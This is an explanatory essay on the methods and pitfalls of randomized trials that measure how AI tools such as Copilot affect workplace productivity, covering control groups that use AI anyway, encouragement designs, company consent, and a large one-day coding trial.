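*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the required sample by about 70%. The best-known workplace results would not meet it. The p-value is about 0.01 for the 26% rise in pull requests that Cui and colleagues estimated, and about 0.03 for the 19% slowdown in METR's first trial. The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether following its guidelines improves research. Still, a stricter threshold seems reasonable when companies may act on a single surprising trial.

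### Control groups that use AI anyway

In a newsletter article about a year of experiments with Copilot, Microsoft reports that people in the control groups of many experiments used AI although they weren't supposed to. It concludes that "There's no such thing as a 'non-user' anymore". Microsoft sells AI tools and benefits from that impression, but the admission also weakens its own evidence, because the article's claim that Copilot users worked faster and produced better results comes from comparing them with these control groups.

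Personal accounts are the most obvious source of contamination. An employer can withhold a licence but can't easily stop someone from asking a chatbot on their phone, or using AI at home and bringing in the answer. People can also use AI without choosing to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI on chemical and biological tasks, warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that AI now writes some of the pages they find. Researchers in that field sometimes limit the control group to online resources as they were in 2023, but a company would struggle to impose that limit on its staff for six months. Many code editors now include AI autocomplete, which causes a similar problem.

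Researchers can look for hidden AI use in the control group, but they usually have to guess how much there was. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 31% of the control group left the experiment's page during the task. The researchers found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6% of the group and an abrupt jump in word count for another 7%. They therefore estimated that 13% of the control group used AI, which makes the difference in use between the groups about 70 percentage points. If everyone who left the page had used AI, the difference would be about 53 points and the estimated effect of using AI would be a third larger. That assumption is extreme, because 19% of the treatment group also left the page even though it included an AI assistant.

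Contamination generally moves the measured effect of access towards zero, whether the tool helps people or slows them down. Researchers can estimate the effect of use by dividing the effect of access by the difference in use between the groups, but this corrects only for the use they detect. If they miss some use in the control group, the difference looks larger than it is and the estimated effect of use is too close to zero.

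The correction also fails if people use AI only where it helps most. Suppose that in every ten tasks, AI saves 5 minutes on each of nine and an hour on the other, so the treatment group saves 105 minutes. People in the control group follow the rules on the nine but break them on the tenth, which saves them 60 minutes. The measured difference is 45 minutes. The researchers would think contamination was slight, because the control group used AI on only one task in ten. But dividing 45 minutes by the 90-percentage-point gap in use gives an estimate of 50 minutes, less than half the true saving.

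If both groups use ChatGPT equally, a trial of Copilot measures what Copilot adds for people who already have ChatGPT. That is probably what a company wants to know when deciding whether to buy licences, but an economist studying how much AI has changed office work needs a different measure.

Strict bans can bias the result the other way, making AI's estimated benefit too large. People who have relied on AI for a year may work more slowly without it than they did before they adopted it, because they have forgotten commands or built their routines around it. Comparing them with AI users measures the effect of losing the tool, which could be much larger than the effect of getting it.

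### Encouraging people instead of banning AI

One alternative is to let everyone choose whether to use the tool and encourage a random half to use it. Nobody has to give anything up, so people have little reason to refuse to take part. But encouragement often changes few people's behaviour, and the required sample grows with the inverse square of the increase in use, so a trial that raises use by 20 percentage points needs 25 times as many people as one that raises it by 100. At Microsoft, emails alone persuaded fewer than half of the treatment group to sign up. Accenture did better with training and managers' encouragement, though these might also change how hard people work. There will be few people left to encourage as AI use becomes nearly universal.

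Companies can also give everyone AI and randomise something else, such as the features or training each person gets. Microsoft says in its newsletter article that the largest gains came when people received guidance on using AI for specific tasks. It gives no figures, but a company could test the claim without taking AI away from anyone.

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. All 388 employees in the trial had Microsoft Copilot. The researchers randomly assigned each of 194 pairs to one of two ways of working during a one-day training event. In the first task, each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. The control group worked however they liked. The treatment group had to meet on Teams, talk the plan through, and ask Copilot to write a draft from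 the transcript.

The treatment group's plans scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, and the control group's scored 15.6. The trial can't separate any harm done by the procedure from the effect of the time of day, because the whole control group worked in the morning and the whole treatment group in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues point out that the gap is about three times as large as the biggest time-of-day effects in earlier research on mental performance. Tiredness is therefore unlikely to explain all of it, but a slow network or rushed organisers that afternoon could also have contributed. Running both versions in each session would have avoided the problem.

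Many pairs also couldn't follow the procedure. Of the 62 treatment pairs that produced a plan and answered questions about how they had worked, 23 could not meet online. Only 71 of the 97 treatment pairs produced a plan, compared with 93 of 97 in the control group. To check how much the missing plans could matter, Farach and colleagues left out either the best or the worst quarter or so of the control group's plans. The treatment group still scored between 3.3 and 7.0 points lower. The result is fairly good evidence against imposing this procedure when the technology is unreliable, but weak evidence about how well it works when people can follow it.

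An AI model graded the plans and tended to give longer ones higher scores. Adjusting for length reduced the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. In a second task, the treatment group received training that presented AI as a "thought partner" and the control group received ordinary Copilot training. The grader gave 68% of the answers full marks, which left little room to detect a difference. People worked alone on this task, but Farach and colleagues allowed for similarities between partners and estimated a correlation of 0.14. Because each pair gave at most two answers and many answers were missing, the 210 answers carried about as much information as 200 independent ones.

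Trials like this don't need a control group without AI, so they avoid the problem of control participants using it. But they can't show how much AI helps compared with no AI, and they still have the other problems of running a trial.

### What companies allow

A trial in a company needs the consent of managers who have work to finish. Cui and colleagues report that whether the organisers could persuade managers to delay Copilot depended on the manager and on how important Copilot seemed. Some of the Microsoft teams that asked for it early were working on AI products. Managers are less willing to wait for a tool as it becomes more valuable, so the most important trials are the hardest to run.

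Randomising larger units, such as teams or offices, requires more consent. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy*, describe the logistical burden as "extraordinary". They add that the firms willing to do it tend to be large and well resourced, which leaves out the smaller workplaces where most people work. They have a reason to stress the difficulty of real trials, since they propose testing rollouts on AI simulations of employees first, but the list of companies in the table supports their point about size. Simulations might help a firm choose which rollout to test, but they can't replace the test because nobody knows whether simulated staff would respond to a new tool as real staff do. Vaid and Whillans also recommend running real pilots after the simulations.

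Companies also change during a trial. Accenture's first trial lost many participants and part of its usage data because of layoffs. Researchers can reduce this risk a little by agreeing with the company at the start that logging will continue whatever happens. They can also run the trial in several firms. The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial still had 61 firms after five left early.

The tool may also change during a trial. GitHub probably updated Copilot during the trials that Cui and colleagues analysed, and they suggest that Microsoft's estimate may be smaller because its trial started early. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the length of a trial. This is sensible for a trial lasting a day or a week, but over six months it would leave the treatment group with an outdated tool that no company would choose. In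 a trial that long, it makes more sense to record each update and compare the groups before and after it.

Firms can also decide what outsiders learn. The electronics manufacturer remains anonymous, and Gap's confidentiality agreements prevent the researchers from sharing its employees' data. There is no sign that either firm hid a bad result, but nobody knows how many other companies have run trials without disclosing them.

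Selective publication would matter a lot with estimates this noisy. Suppose a tool raises output by 10%, and many firms test it with a standard error of 13 percentage points, about the same as that of the estimated effect of use at Microsoft. An estimate would have to exceed 25% to be significantly above zero. If firms published only estimates that large, every published estimate would be at least two and a half times the true effect. Registering trials before they start would at least show how many never reported a result.

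### A one-day trial with 6,806 people

METR suggests short, intense trials with better pay as one way to get people to work without AI. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University registered a one-day trial on 7 August 2026, the day it was due to begin. They randomised 6,806 employees of a large IT services company in India and expected about 5,000 to attend.

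The researchers randomly gave each person no AI, GitHub Copilot with only Claude Haiku (the weakest of the three models in the trial), or Copilot with Haiku and two stronger Claude models. Everyone had two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven programming tasks. In one block, chosen at random, the tasks came as formal specifications, and in the other as transcripts of a non-technical colleague explaining what was needed. Automatic tests that participants couldn't see determined the scores.

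The design deals with several problems in earlier trials. Participants learned whether they had AI only when they first logged in, so nobody could stay at home to avoid working without it. The researchers supplied the tasks, so participants couldn't hold any back. The source code had never been online, so neither the participants nor the models could have seen it before. It is also easier to keep other AI tools out for a day on the company's premises than for months of ordinary work.

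The trial should also give precise results. The group without AI has 849 people, all in technical roles, and each AI group has about 1,700 people in those roles. If three-quarters of them attended, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations in a single block. The diary trial needed a difference about five times as large.

The company removed everyone's existing AI tools without warning. This reduced contamination, but people who normally coded with AI had no time to get used to working without it, so the comparison with the no-AI group could overstate what AI adds for them. The comparison between weaker and stronger models is less affected, because both groups had AI.

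Bennett and colleagues gave AI to all 2,556 participants in roles such as sales and marketing, so there is no randomised comparison with working unaided for this group. They thought it would be unfair and demotivating to ask people without coding skills to program alone, and assumed these participants would have scored zero without AI. That is probably close to the truth for most, but the analysis will count any points they could have earned themselves as gains from AI.

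The researchers also left out tasks that the strongest available model solved at its first attempt from the written specification. These tasks would have shown little about human skill, since participants could have pasted in the instructions. But they are also tasks on which AI could save a developer the most time, like those that METR's participants held back. Unlike METR, Bennett and colleagues know which tasks they removed and could measure how long people take to do them without AI.
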